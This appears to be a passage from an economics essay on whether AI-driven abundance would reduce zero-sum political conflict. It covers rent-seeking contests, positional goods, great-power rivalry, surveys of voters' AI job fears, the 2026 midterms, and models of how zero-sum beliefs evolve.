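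Now suppose two equal groups compete for all the income that the next government could give to someone else. If this is 20 percent of the economy, they spend 10 percent of the economy on the contest. If AI replaces many wages with transfers, so that politics decides who gets 60 percent of all income, they spend 30 percent. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how growth could raise the stakes. Making the whole economy ten times larger wouldn't reduce either percentage.

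Most people could still be richer, even with much more political conflict. In an economy of 100, the smaller contest leaves 90 for other uses and the larger one leaves 70. If AI also raised output by more than about 29 percent, more would be left over than before.

Real contests would probably use up less than this. The formula assumes that rivals are equally strong, care only about their average winnings, and each act as a single player. But a group of millions is hard to organise because each member would rather leave the effort to others. Tullock himself pointed to cases in which rivals spent far less than the prize was worth. *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, a book about the long debate that followed, accepts that spending could be much less or much more than the prize, depending on how the contest works.

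How much groups spend on a contest depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. *From Monopoly to Competition* includes a parameter for this. If it is half as large as in the basic model, the two groups in the example spend 15 percent of the economy instead of 30. If it is twice as large, they spend the entire 60 percent. Spending also depends on how quickly costs rise with effort. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) considers a case where the cost of effort rises with its square, as it might if campaigners had already used the cheapest ways to win votes. Tripling the prize then makes the contest nine times as costly, so the contestants use up a larger fraction of the prize.

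People also spend time on politics. Someone deciding whether to spend a weekend protesting would weigh the hours against how much the outcome matters to her, so V should be measured in utility. If incomes rose tenfold and a tenth of everyone's income was still at stake, people with logarithmic utility would protest for as many hours as before. If their utility were −1/c, they would protest a tenth as long, and if it were 2√c, about three times as long. The abundance and contest arguments are therefore less opposed than they look, since both depend on how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer and how much income politics can reallocate.

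Fixed rules can reduce the amount that politics can reallocate. Suppose a law settles who gets 50 of the 60 percent, and nobody expects it to change. The prize shrinks to 10 percent of the economy, and the two groups spend only 5 percent on the contest. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the next government will reopen the law, the expected prize is

10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20

and spending doubles to 10 percent. Alaska's dividend formula kept most of this contest out of politics for more than three decades, until a governor's veto and a court ruling showed how easily politicians could set it aside.

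A constitutional rule or private ownership would be harder to reverse. But groups would fight much harder over a rule that might last 50 years than over one year's budget. If people believed that decisions made over a few years would settle who owned the AI economy, the fight could be worst just before the rules were fixed.

### Goods that growth can't multiply

If AI doubles the output of food or medicine, everyone can have more, but it can't put more than a tenth of the population in the richest tenth. The economist Fred Hirsch made this distinction the basis of *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional good" for things whose value depends on having more of them than others do. Hirsch observed that when everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees better. He expected people to care more about positional goods as their material needs were met, so growth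 would not end struggles over distribution.

Prime land is partly like this too. Suppose a town has 100 households and ten houses on the seafront. If every income doubles, the price of those houses will roughly double and the same families will probably live in them. If only the owners of AI companies become richer, they can outbid some of the present residents, who will lose their place on the seafront even though the town as a whole is wealthier. The supply of good locations isn't completely fixed, because builders can sometimes add more homes and faster transport can bring more places within easy reach of a city, but some locations will always be better than others.

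Surveys suggest that many people care about relative income. In a study published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half preferred the first world, where they would earn less but still more than others. Far fewer would accept shorter holidays in order to have longer ones than others. Taken literally, the answers about income imply that about half of these people would dislike an AI boom that doubled their income but multiplied everyone else's by eight. The choice was hypothetical, though, and people might choose differently if they actually had to give up $50,000.

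In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes experiments with real products in which people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for something when they learned that other participants, chosen at random, couldn't have it. Participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anybody. In another experiment, where people bid for art prints, making a print the only copy raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made it but by only 21 percent if AI had, apparently because people felt that anything a machine had made could be made again.

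Imas thinks this is good for employment. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, such as teaching, nursing, live performance and craft work, where customers are paying partly for a human being. This demand is hard to satisfy because people keep comparing themselves with others, so there should still be jobs even when machines can make almost everything.

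The same finding weakens the hope that abundance will end zero-sum conflict. If a print is worth more because others can't have it, part of the buyer's gain depends on excluding them. If a richer society spent more on exclusivity, it would spend more on something that not everyone can have. But this doesn't apply to the whole relational sector, since a patient can value a kind nurse without wanting other patients to have a worse one.

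Philip Trammell, another economist, doubts that spending will shift so far. In a reply to Imas, he points out that rich people have long spent more than poor people on human performers, and that we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, yet we spend almost none of our income on them. This is probably because inventors kept creating new things to buy. If AI does the same, it could weaken the demand for human work, but it might also distract people from competing over rank.

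Another reply is that people can seek status in many separate communities. A mediocre earner may be the best player in her chess club, a respected member of her church or the person everyone asks about old motorcycles. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the best way for a society to avoid large differences in self-esteem is to have no single agreed ranking. If people cared about different things, more of them could think well of themselves. AI could help by giving people more free time and making it easier to find others who share an unusual interest.

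Nozick also gave an example that shows the limits of this reply. A man in an isolated village makes 15 basketball shots out of 150, and everyone thinks he is very good because the others make only one, until the professional player Jerry West visits. Communities protect people's status only if members don't compare themselves with outsiders, and the internet makes that difficult. Being the best player in a chess club also can't get someone a house by the sea or a say in how the government divides AI income.

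Political power is even harder to increase for everyone at once. A better government can benefit everybody, but if one group gains more control over its decisions, others must have less. People who become much richer through AI could still correctly believe that they are losing political influence to its owners.

### Rivalry between states

A military lead is a positional good too. If AI made two rival armies twice as strong, neither would gain an advantage over the other. Richer countries can also buy more weapons, so a country may see a rival's ordinary economic growth as a threat, even when both countries' citizens are better off.

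*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing blocs, one of which starts 3 to 24 months ahead in AI technology, its use and the hardware it needs. The follower may catch up by copying the technology. But the leader's advantages can also reinforce one another, because wider use produces better AI and higher income pays for more hardware.

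Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, each covering 20 years, in which one bloc had a head start over another. Depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the blocs moved back towards equality in 20 to 24 percent of simulations, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent. In the rest, the gap tended to widen slowly, and the leader was on average about 30 percent richer at the end. If a leader with 100 times the follower's income spent a tenth of its own income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

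These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. In about 96 percent of the runs with a 100-fold gap, better AI directly accelerated further AI progress. The strength of this effect could range from −0.30 to 0.50, so more than three-fifths of the range was positive before the simulations began. A researcher who expected AI progress to usually spread quickly to rivals could choose a different range and find far fewer extreme gaps.

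The model also compares the two blocs' incomes, so a 100-fold gap doesn't mean that the follower has become poorer. Its citizens could be enjoying the fastest growth in their history. The outcome would be positive-sum for their living standards, but it could be disastrous for their government's ability to defend them.

This tempts the follower to hold the leader back. Sytsma tested two policies the follower might adopt once the leader was five times richer. The more effective one restricted the leader's access to chips and made it harder to expand its hardware. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases where AI didn't accelerate its own progress, but in only 12 percent of those where it did. Acting earlier generally worked better, so a government that expected to fall behind would have a reason to obstruct its rival while the gap was still small. If both sides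 did this, the world could end up with less output and no more security.

Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the idea of an arms race is misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that many countries can use to grow. The leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, but their home countries are not necessarily in the same position. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so even rivals depend on one another's factories. The essay recommends that countries other than the United States and China secure a useful place in these supply chains instead of choosing a side.

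This is persuasive for most civilian uses of AI. A hospital in Vietnam can benefit from a diagnostic system developed in California or Shenzhen, and the developer gains from the sale. It is less persuasive for military uses, because a country can't share in its rival's lead. Trade can also become part of the conflict. The same essay accuses the United States of using its control of key infrastructure to punish countries that don't follow its interests. A government could therefore gain from importing AI and still have good reason to worry about depending on it.

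## Why voters suspect that AI's gains come at their expense

A translator whose pay falls as AI improves has good reason to think that others are gaining at her expense. Most voters don't yet know whether they will be in her position. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) argues that this uncertainty can be enough to make people suspicious of policies that others support. In its model, a majority can reject a policy that would benefit most voters, even though everyone is rational and nobody starts out believing that gains generally come at others' expense.

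### How uncertainty can defeat a good policy

In their leading example, Ann, Bella and Carol vote on a reform. If they reject it, each gets 0. If they pass it, two of them gain 2 each and the third loses 3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so the average result is a gain of one-third per person:

(2 + 2 − 3) / 3 = 1/3

Each voter has a small chance of finding out whether she would gain or lose, and nobody knows what the others have found out.

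Suppose Ann has found out nothing and expects other uninformed voters to vote no. Her vote matters only if Bella and Carol disagree. In that case, whoever votes yes must know that she would gain, while the one voting no is probably as uninformed as Ann. Only one winning place is left for the two of them, so Ann's chance of gaining falls from two-thirds to about one-half. Her expected result is now a loss:

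½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −½

So Ann votes no. Bella and Carol reason the same way, as Ann expected. The table shows the results if each voter has a 10 percent chance of knowing how the reform would affect her.

| What the voters know | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows whether she would gain or lose | The reform passes by 2 votes to 1 |
| Nobody knows, and all three are aware of this | The reform passes by 3 votes to 0 |
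| Each may privately know, and uninformed voters are suspicious | The reform fails 99 percent of the time |

In the last case, the reform passes only if both winners know they would gain, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent.

This result depends on what the voters expect of one another. If Ann expected uninformed voters to vote yes, she would infer from a no vote by Bella or Carol that the loser was someone else, so she would vote yes. The same three people with the same information can therefore pass or reject the reform.

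Ali and colleagues call a decision *adversely correlated* if good news for others can be bad news for an uninformed voter. To define this exactly, suppose there are n voters, and let V(k) be what an uninformed voter expects to gain from the policy if k others have learned that they would gain and nobody has learned that they would lose. The decision is adversely correlated if

V(k) < 0 for at least one k from 1 to (n − 1) / 2

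With three voters, k can only be 1, and V(1) is the −½ that Ann calculated.

Good news for others can also be good news for everyone. If a new medicine works either for all patients or for none, hearing that it cured Bella should make Ann more hopeful. Ali and colleagues prove that if this hope always outweighs the suspicion that others' gains come at one's own expense, and few voters have private information, the better policy wins almost every time. Otherwise, suspicion can defeat it.

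### What makes the suspicion disappear

The effect disappears if voters learn only about the total, such as how many people would gain or how fast the economy would grow. If Ann knows that Bella has heard an encouraging growth forecast, Ann has no reason to think Bella has taken one of a limited number of winning places. She would have a reason if Bella's news were about who is first in line for the gains. Ali and colleagues contrast Ronald Reagan, who said in 1982 that free trade served economic progress, with Donald Trump, who said in 2016 that insiders were getting rich while the American people got poorer.

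Compensation also helps, because voters have less to fear if the winners share their gains with the losers. Information that everyone receives at the same time helps too. In September 2008, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, which many Americans saw as a gift from taxpayers to Wall Street. Four days later, after one of the largest one-day falls in stock market history, Congress passed it. Ali and colleagues suggest that the crash gave everyone the same evidence that the whole economy was in danger. The crash also frightened politicians, so the episode illustrates the model but is only weak evidence for it.

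### Applying the model to AI

Ali and colleagues write about trade, immigration and bailouts, so applying their model to AI is an inference. Suppose a country votes on whether to let AI spread quickly. Nine in ten people would gain $2,000 a year, and one in ten would lose $15,000 because AI took over their work. The average person would gain $300:

0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 15,000 = 300

An uninformed voter considers what a tie would mean. If only people who know they will gain vote yes, these known winners make up half the electorate. Of the other half, only four-fifths will gain, so her own chance falls from 90 to 80 percent:

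0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 15,000 = −1,400

She votes no. With these numbers, a large electorate could reject AI even if almost half of voters already knew how it would affect them.

Now suppose the government taxes each winner $1,500 and pays each loser $13,500. Winners keep $500, losers are down $1,500, and the same voter expects to gain $100:

0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 1,500 = 100

Compensation could therefore win her vote without raising total income, but only if she believed the government would pay it. Ali and colleagues suggest that voters may judge this by whether governments compensated people who lost out from earlier changes.

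One version of the model includes elites, who receive the gains first and support the policy whatever others do. The more elites there are, the worse an ordinary voter's chances of gaining look. AI executives and investors seem to fit this description. When they campaign for lighter regulation, a voter may conclude mainly that they expect to benefit and that less will be left for her.

The model probably explains only part of the suspicion of AI. Few people work out what a tie in an election would mean, although many wonder what a policy's supporters know that they don't. Ali and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, participants distrusted better-informed partners whose interests conflicted with their own, but also failed to trust those whose interests matched. The larger problem is that the voters in the model all agree at first that the policy is good on average, while many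 people don't believe that about AI.

### Who people expect to gain

For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians in November 2023. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that was adopting generative AI. They then predicted how the company's profits, sales, prices and product quality would change, along with its workers' skills, wages and jobs. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method for grouping people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups.

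| Group | Share | Effect on companies | Effect on consumers | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Higher profits | Worse products at higher prices | AI replaces their skills; lower wages and less hiring |
| Complementers | 33.5% | Higher sales and profits | Better products, but higher prices | AI improves their skills; wages rise or stay the same, but hiring falls |
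| Uncertains | 17% | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |

The largest group thus expects companies to gain while consumers and workers lose. Even the optimistic Complementers tend to expect higher prices and less hiring.

Respondents could choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular overall. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining, while Substituters were more likely to choose taxing or regulating AI and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Borwein and colleagues suggest that Substituters may see immigrants as extra competition for a shrinking number of jobs.

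American Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020, but Canadian Substituters were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. Trump's second administration has since allied itself with the leading AI companies. Borwein and colleagues doubt this has changed many Republican voters' beliefs, and think the party could eventually direct those voters' worries toward immigration.

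Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found similar pessimism a year later. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy as part of a preregistered experiment. Of the 3,304 who didn't read a political statement about AI, 66 percent expected AI to reduce employment and 24 percent expected an increase. Almost two-thirds wanted politicians to intervene. These opinions don't seem to rest on much technical knowledge, since only 24 percent knew that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

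The other participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three slightly raised support for redistribution. Even reading that AI would create jobs may have made people think about who would need help.

Participants could also say whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements made them about 3 points less willing to sign any. Overall, 43 percent said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. The statements also had more influence on people who started with the opposite view, which brought the two sides closer together. Battiston and colleagues think this may help explain why parties looking for divisive issues had mostly left AI alone.

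The research company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 American adults in the workforce between June 11 and 16, 2026, for Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group. According to the group's *AI at Work* (2026), 51 percent thought that widespread use of AI at work would "only or mostly benefit" owners and executives. Six percent thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven expected nobody to benefit.

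An advocacy group has an interest in such a result, but the gap between 51 and 6 percent is too large for small changes in wording to explain. The implications of the answers are less clear, because someone can expect owners to get most of the benefits and still expect workers to get some. However, two-thirds of respondents also expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. Better-educated respondents were more hopeful about their own jobs. Among college graduates, 46 percent thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19 percent of those with a high school education.

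### Fear of losing a job and the layoffs so far

Workers fear much more job loss than researchers have been able to measure. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 Americans in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked for the probability "that you will lose your job due to generative AI" in the next two years. The average answer was 20 percent.

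Answers varied widely around that average. Among people who didn't use AI at work, 53 percent put the chance below 5 percent, so a worried minority accounts for much of the average. People who used AI at work gave an average estimate of 25 percent, compared with 18 percent for those who didn't. Among users, an extra ten hours a week with AI was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even within the same broad occupation. The most worried users were more likely to use AI for programming or mathematics, and much less likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people learn what AI can do by watching it perform the central tasks of their own jobs.

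To see whether the fears had come true, the researchers compared occupations where AI could do more of the work with those where it could do less, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs. An occupation with ten percentage points more predicted AI use had about 2.7 percent fewer postings, and its workers' monthly chance of becoming unemployed was about 0.14 percentage points higher, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

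These results are consistent with larger job losses than they first suggest. The 95 percent confidence interval for unemployment includes a rise as large as 0.37 points a month, about a third of the usual rate of 1.1 percent. Hartley and colleagues also tried another measure of exposure to AI, developed at Anthropic, and found 11 percent fewer job postings for each ten points of predicted use. They distrust this result because the measure relies on observed use, and struggling firms may adopt AI to cut costs. Other researchers have found job losses among young workers.

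Comparing the workers' forecasts directly with these data is also unfair because they cover different periods. In March 2026, workers were forecasting the next two years, while the postings data end in February 2025 and the employment data in late 2025. Their fears had not come true by the time the data end, but they still could.

Using AI doesn't necessarily make people more worried about their own jobs. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found that trying generative AI gave people a more positive view of it and didn't raise their perceived risk of losing their jobs. But they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further left. They seem to have been thinking more about society as a whole than about their own interests. Hartley and colleagues observed a correlation rather than running an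 experiment, so their result may simply reflect that workers in threatened jobs use AI more.

Telling people that AI will arrive sooner has little effect on their policy views. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the groups hardly differed in their support for retraining, a basic income or other responses. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found the earlier dates hard to believe.

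The university's headline overstates the result, because small differences between the groups don't mean that people weren't worried. But the result does suggest that forecasts alone are unlikely to produce a political reaction. Battiston and colleagues changed policy views more with statements about who would gain or lose and what politicians should do about it.

### Job fears and trust in democracy

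Believing that AI destroys jobs may also weaken people's trust in democracy. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, after controls for political views, social background and attitudes to technology.

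In a 2021 survey, conducted before most people had used a chatbot, Europeans leaned slightly toward the view that AI destroys jobs. Their average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale, only 0.16 above the midpoint, although ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy Before Job Loss Even Happens* describes it as well above.

Granulo and colleagues then ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants considered a future in which AI eliminated more jobs than it created, and others considered one in which it created more than it eliminated. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with AI's development. ScienceBlog reports that the effect was very large.

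The experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the survey. But they compared a bleak future with a bright one, so the bright one may have caused some of the difference by raising people's trust. People were also responding to an imagined future, and their everyday trust in democracy may be harder to change. As with the European workers exposed to robots, losing trust in democracy doesn't necessarily mean seeing politics as zero-sum.

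The finding about engagement also seems to conflict with the petition experiment, in which the optimistic statement made people less willing to sign, though the two studies measured different things. Someone who has lost faith in politics might still sign a petition against a particular threat, especially if it takes only a few clicks.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the November 2026 American midterm elections. But when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1 percent. When asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters ranked AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

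Exit polls seem to contradict Buchanan, probably because the questions differed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues*, reports that voters told NBC they were most concerned about the economy. A voter can consider data centers one of several important issues and still name the cost of living when asked what decided her vote.

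Opposition to data centers crossed party lines. CBS found that large majorities, including most Republicans, didn't want one in their community, though Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

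The AI industry spent heavily on elections and did badly in close races. Much of the money went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that one of them, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million by June. It also suggests that the industry's spending made AI a more visible issue. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) counts cryptocurrency and AI groups together. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

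The model would predict this if voters took the industry's support for a candidate as bad news for themselves. A simpler explanation is that many of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed might have lost whoever had paid for their advertising. Most of them were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), but in the same election Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Industry money also doesn't always provoke a backlash. Alex Bores, who campaigned for AI safety rules, lost a Democratic primary in New York in June.

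A resident can vote against a data center without opposing AI. She may use AI every day but expect noise and higher electricity bills in her town while the profits go elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard voters ask who would benefit from a fast-changing economy. He told a *Newsweek* webinar that they were angry because they felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control." They were complaining about power as much as money, so cheaper services or a larger dividend might not satisfy them.

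In Free Systems, Andrew Hall predicted demands for punitive policies once unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. The elections didn't test that prediction, but they suggest that voters will support restrictions on the industry well before AI becomes the main reason for their vote.

### Expecting to lose from AI is not a zero-sum outlook

Like workers who have already lost their jobs, people who expect to lose from AI are not necessarily zero-sum thinkers. A call-centre worker might expect an AI system to take her job but still believe that trade and immigration benefit both sides. She would look worried in the surveys of AI and score low on the zero-sum index. An investor who expects to get rich from AI but believes that all wealth comes at someone else's expense would show the opposite pattern.

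Borwein and colleagues write that for Substituters, AI is "a zero-sum economic force," but they report no general measure of zero-sum thinking. Their other results give mixed hints about whether Substituters think this way in general. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to want less immigration, as zero-sum thinkers tend to be. But Complementers were more likely to want restrictions on trade, even though the zero-sum index includes the belief that one country gains from trade at another's expense. This may be because respondents could choose at most three policies, so those who chose to tax and regulate AI had fewer choices left for trade. American Substituters also leaned Republican in 2023, while Democrats score slightly higher on the index.

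The surveys by Hartley and colleagues and Ipsos have the same gap, because they cover people's fear of losing their jobs and their beliefs about who benefits from AI, but not whether they think in zero-sum terms more generally. Researchers could close it by asking the same people the eight questions about AI's effects and the four questions in the zero-sum index, and recording how much of their work AI can do. If people with high index scores expect companies to gain at workers' expense whether or not their own jobs are at risk, a general zero-sum outlook probably shapes their view of AI. If workers in exposed jobs expect to lose regardless of their index scores, they are more likely judging their own situation, and a credible promise of compensation would have a better chance of changing their minds.

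## How quickly beliefs follow changed conditions

Even if an AI boom gave people good reason to stop thinking in zero-sum terms, they might not stop at once. Children learn beliefs from parents and neighbours whose experience may be decades out of date. As a result, people can go on seeing zero-sum conflict in situations that no longer involve it, which Chinoy and colleagues call "cultural mismatch". If this mismatch lasts long, voters ten years into a boom could still be acting on beliefs they formed before it.

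### Traces of slavery and immigration

Slavery in the United States ended in 1865, but people who report an enslaved ancestor still tend to think in more zero-sum terms. Chinoy and colleagues expected this because slavery was a zero-sum or even negative-sum institution, in which the enslaver took from the enslaved. Black respondents who reported an enslaved ancestor scored 0.020 higher on the zero-sum index than other Black respondents of similar age, income, education and party. The difference was 0.083 in the whole sample and 0.144 among white respondents.

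The larger figures are less reliable. Respondents could count any form of enslavement, including concentration camps and indentured servitude. When later waves of the survey listed six episodes, 11 percent of respondents said the Holocaust applied to their ancestors, and nearly 5 percent said the same of the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. The US government interned about 120,000 people, so the true share for internment must be far smaller. Some respondents probably said yes regardless of the question, and such people also score high on the index.

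The main difficulty with Black respondents is that 44 percent didn't know whether they had an enslaved ancestor. The researchers counted them as having none, so the comparison group almost certainly includes many descendants of enslaved people, which may make the difference look smaller than it is. Excluding these respondents gave a similar result.

Chinoy and colleagues used census records, which don't depend on what families remember about slavery, to find the share of people enslaved in 1860 in the county where each respondent grew up. They estimated a coefficient of 0.035 on that share after controlling for race and enslaved ancestors. Someone from a county where half the population had been enslaved would therefore score about 0.017 higher on zero-sum thinking than someone from a county without slavery. The difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation but still detectable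 after 160 years.

Zero-sum beliefs may have lasted since slavery partly because segregation and discrimination gave later generations their own reasons to think that one group's gains came at another's expense. Black Americans score higher on zero-sum thinking than other groups even when the researchers control for enslaved ancestry, which fits this explanation. Scores are also higher in counties outside the South that received more white Southern migrants between 1900 and 1940. The migrants may have brought zero-sum beliefs with them, or treated their new Black neighbours in ways that taught such beliefs.

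The influence of immigration on beliefs has been shorter-lived. Immigrants score lower on zero-sum thinking, but the difference nearly disappears by their grandchildren's generation. People whose grandparents grew up in counties with many immigrants between 1860 and 1920 also score lower, but people who themselves grew up in such counties do not. Beliefs may last for many generations if conditions keep reinforcing them, but otherwise fade within two or three.

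### When accurate beliefs win

*The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) models how such changes might happen. In the model, people meet in pairs and decide how much effort to put into competing and into cooperating. A share q of their encounters is zero-sum and the rest are positive-sum. Zero-sum-minded people always recognise a zero-sum encounter, but mistake a fraction δ of the positive-sum ones for zero-sum. Positive-sum-minded people make the opposite mistake at the same rate. Either mistake leads people to misdirect their effort.

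If people meet at random, the zero-sum-minded earn more than the others by

s = (r₀ + r₁) × δ × (2q − 1)

where r₀ and r₁ measure the value of choosing the right effort in zero-sum and positive-sum encounters. When fewer than half of encounters are zero-sum, s is negative and the zero-sum-minded do worse. People copy those who are doing better, so the zero-sum-minded share of the population, p, changes at the rate

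s × p × (1 − p)

In Gavrilets and Seabright's model, everyone eventually holds the more accurate view, and they get there faster the more one type of encounter outnumbers the other. Suppose that (r₀ + r₁) × δ is 0.1 a year and that 90 percent of people are zero-sum-minded at first. If 45 percent of encounters are zero-sum, the zero-sum-minded share takes about 440 years to fall to 10 percent. If only 10 percent of encounters are zero-sum, it takes about 55 years. The model isn't tied to calendar time, so only the eightfold difference in speed means much.

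Rapid growth could therefore change beliefs quickly if it made most dealings between people mutually beneficial. But for beliefs to change quickly, people also have to do better by cooperating. If AI did the work and everyone received the same dividend whatever they believed, r₀ and r₁ would be small, and people with an outdated belief would be little worse off for holding it. The formula implies that such a belief could last a long time, although Gavrilets and Seabright don't discuss this case.

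Pressure to agree with others can also preserve a false belief. Call the strength of this pressure c. If c is smaller than the payoff difference, conformity only delays the change. If it is larger, the zero-sum view survives whenever its initial share is above

½ × (1 − s / c)

With s = −0.04 and c = 0.1, this threshold is 70 percent. A society where 80 percent of people were zero-sum-minded when a boom began would become entirely zero-sum-minded, while one that started at 60 percent would abandon the view. If the boom widened the payoff difference to 0.07, the threshold would rise to 85 percent and both societies would abandon zero-sum thinking.

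Politicians, churches and broadcasters can also convert people directly. The table uses the same values of s and c, and assumes that few people see the world as zero-sum when an influential authority begins to promote that view.

| Rate at which the authority converts others | Share who end up zero-sum-minded |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | 20% |
| 0.024 | 30% |
| 0.025 | 100% |

The jump in the last row occurs because, once enough people have converted, others convert to conform. A media company whose income grows with its audience may profit from pushing a society toward this point. Gavrilets and Seabright suggest that zero-sum messages may also be easier to spread, because they appeal to people's fear of loss. Competing authorities of similar strength are more helpful because they weaken conformity and make it easier to give up an outdated view.

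It matters, too, whom people deal with. If people mostly meet others who think as they do, the positive-sum view gains, because its holders benefit from one another's cooperation. When zero-sum and positive-sum encounters have equal stakes, and a fraction ρ of people meet only their own kind, the positive-sum view wins as long as

q < (1 + ρ) / 2

With ρ = 0.2, people could become overly optimistic about a world in which up to 60 percent of encounters were zero-sum. Selective matching helps a false zero-sum view only when the matching is one-sided, as when a broadcaster builds a close community among its followers while everyone else mixes freely. Gavrilets and Seabright offer Fox News as a possible example, but they have no data on whether its viewers became more zero-sum in their thinking.

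### Beliefs that discourage effort

Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development*, revised in 2025, reach a different conclusion about selective matching. They ask why so many societies have beliefs that discourage effort, such as the fear that success attracts witchcraft. In their model, a person who exerts effort x while her partner exerts effort y receives

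A × (√x − α√y) − x / 2

A is the level of technology and α is the degree to which one person's success harms the other. A discouraging belief of strength θ makes a person act as though she would lose a fraction θ of the reward for her effort. The table compares her true payoff under an accurate belief (θ = 0) and a discouraging one (θ = 0.5) when A = 10 and α = 0.5.

| Her belief | Partner has an accurate belief | Partner has a discouraging belief |
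|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 25 |
| Discouraging | −12.5 | 12.5 |

Whoever her partner is, she earns 12.5 more with an accurate belief. But two discouraged people do better than two accurate ones, because they waste less effort taking from each other. If discouraged people meet one another often enough, their false belief spreads. In the long run, the belief that survives has the strength

θ = σ × α

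where σ is the chance that someone's partner is of the same type by selection and not by luck. With σ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, people end up acting as though they would lose a fifth of their reward. If growth reduced α to 0.1, that would eventually fall to 4 percent. Bergeron and colleagues stress that this holds only once enough time has passed since conditions last changed, and the formula doesn't give the number of years.

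The two models seem to conflict on selective matching because they describe different situations. In the first, people can help each other by cooperating. In the second, one person's hard work partly harms the other and never helps them, so holding back is considerate. In both, selective matching favours the mistake that leads people to treat their partners better.

To test their ideas, Bergeron and colleagues surveyed residents of Kananga, a city of about 1.6 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They asked about 200 people in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019 whether gains in income, trade, power and happiness came at others' expense. In both surveys, respondents who saw the world as more zero-sum were more envious of others' success. They also held stronger traditional religious beliefs in 2015, but that relationship was much weaker and no longer statistically significant in 2019.

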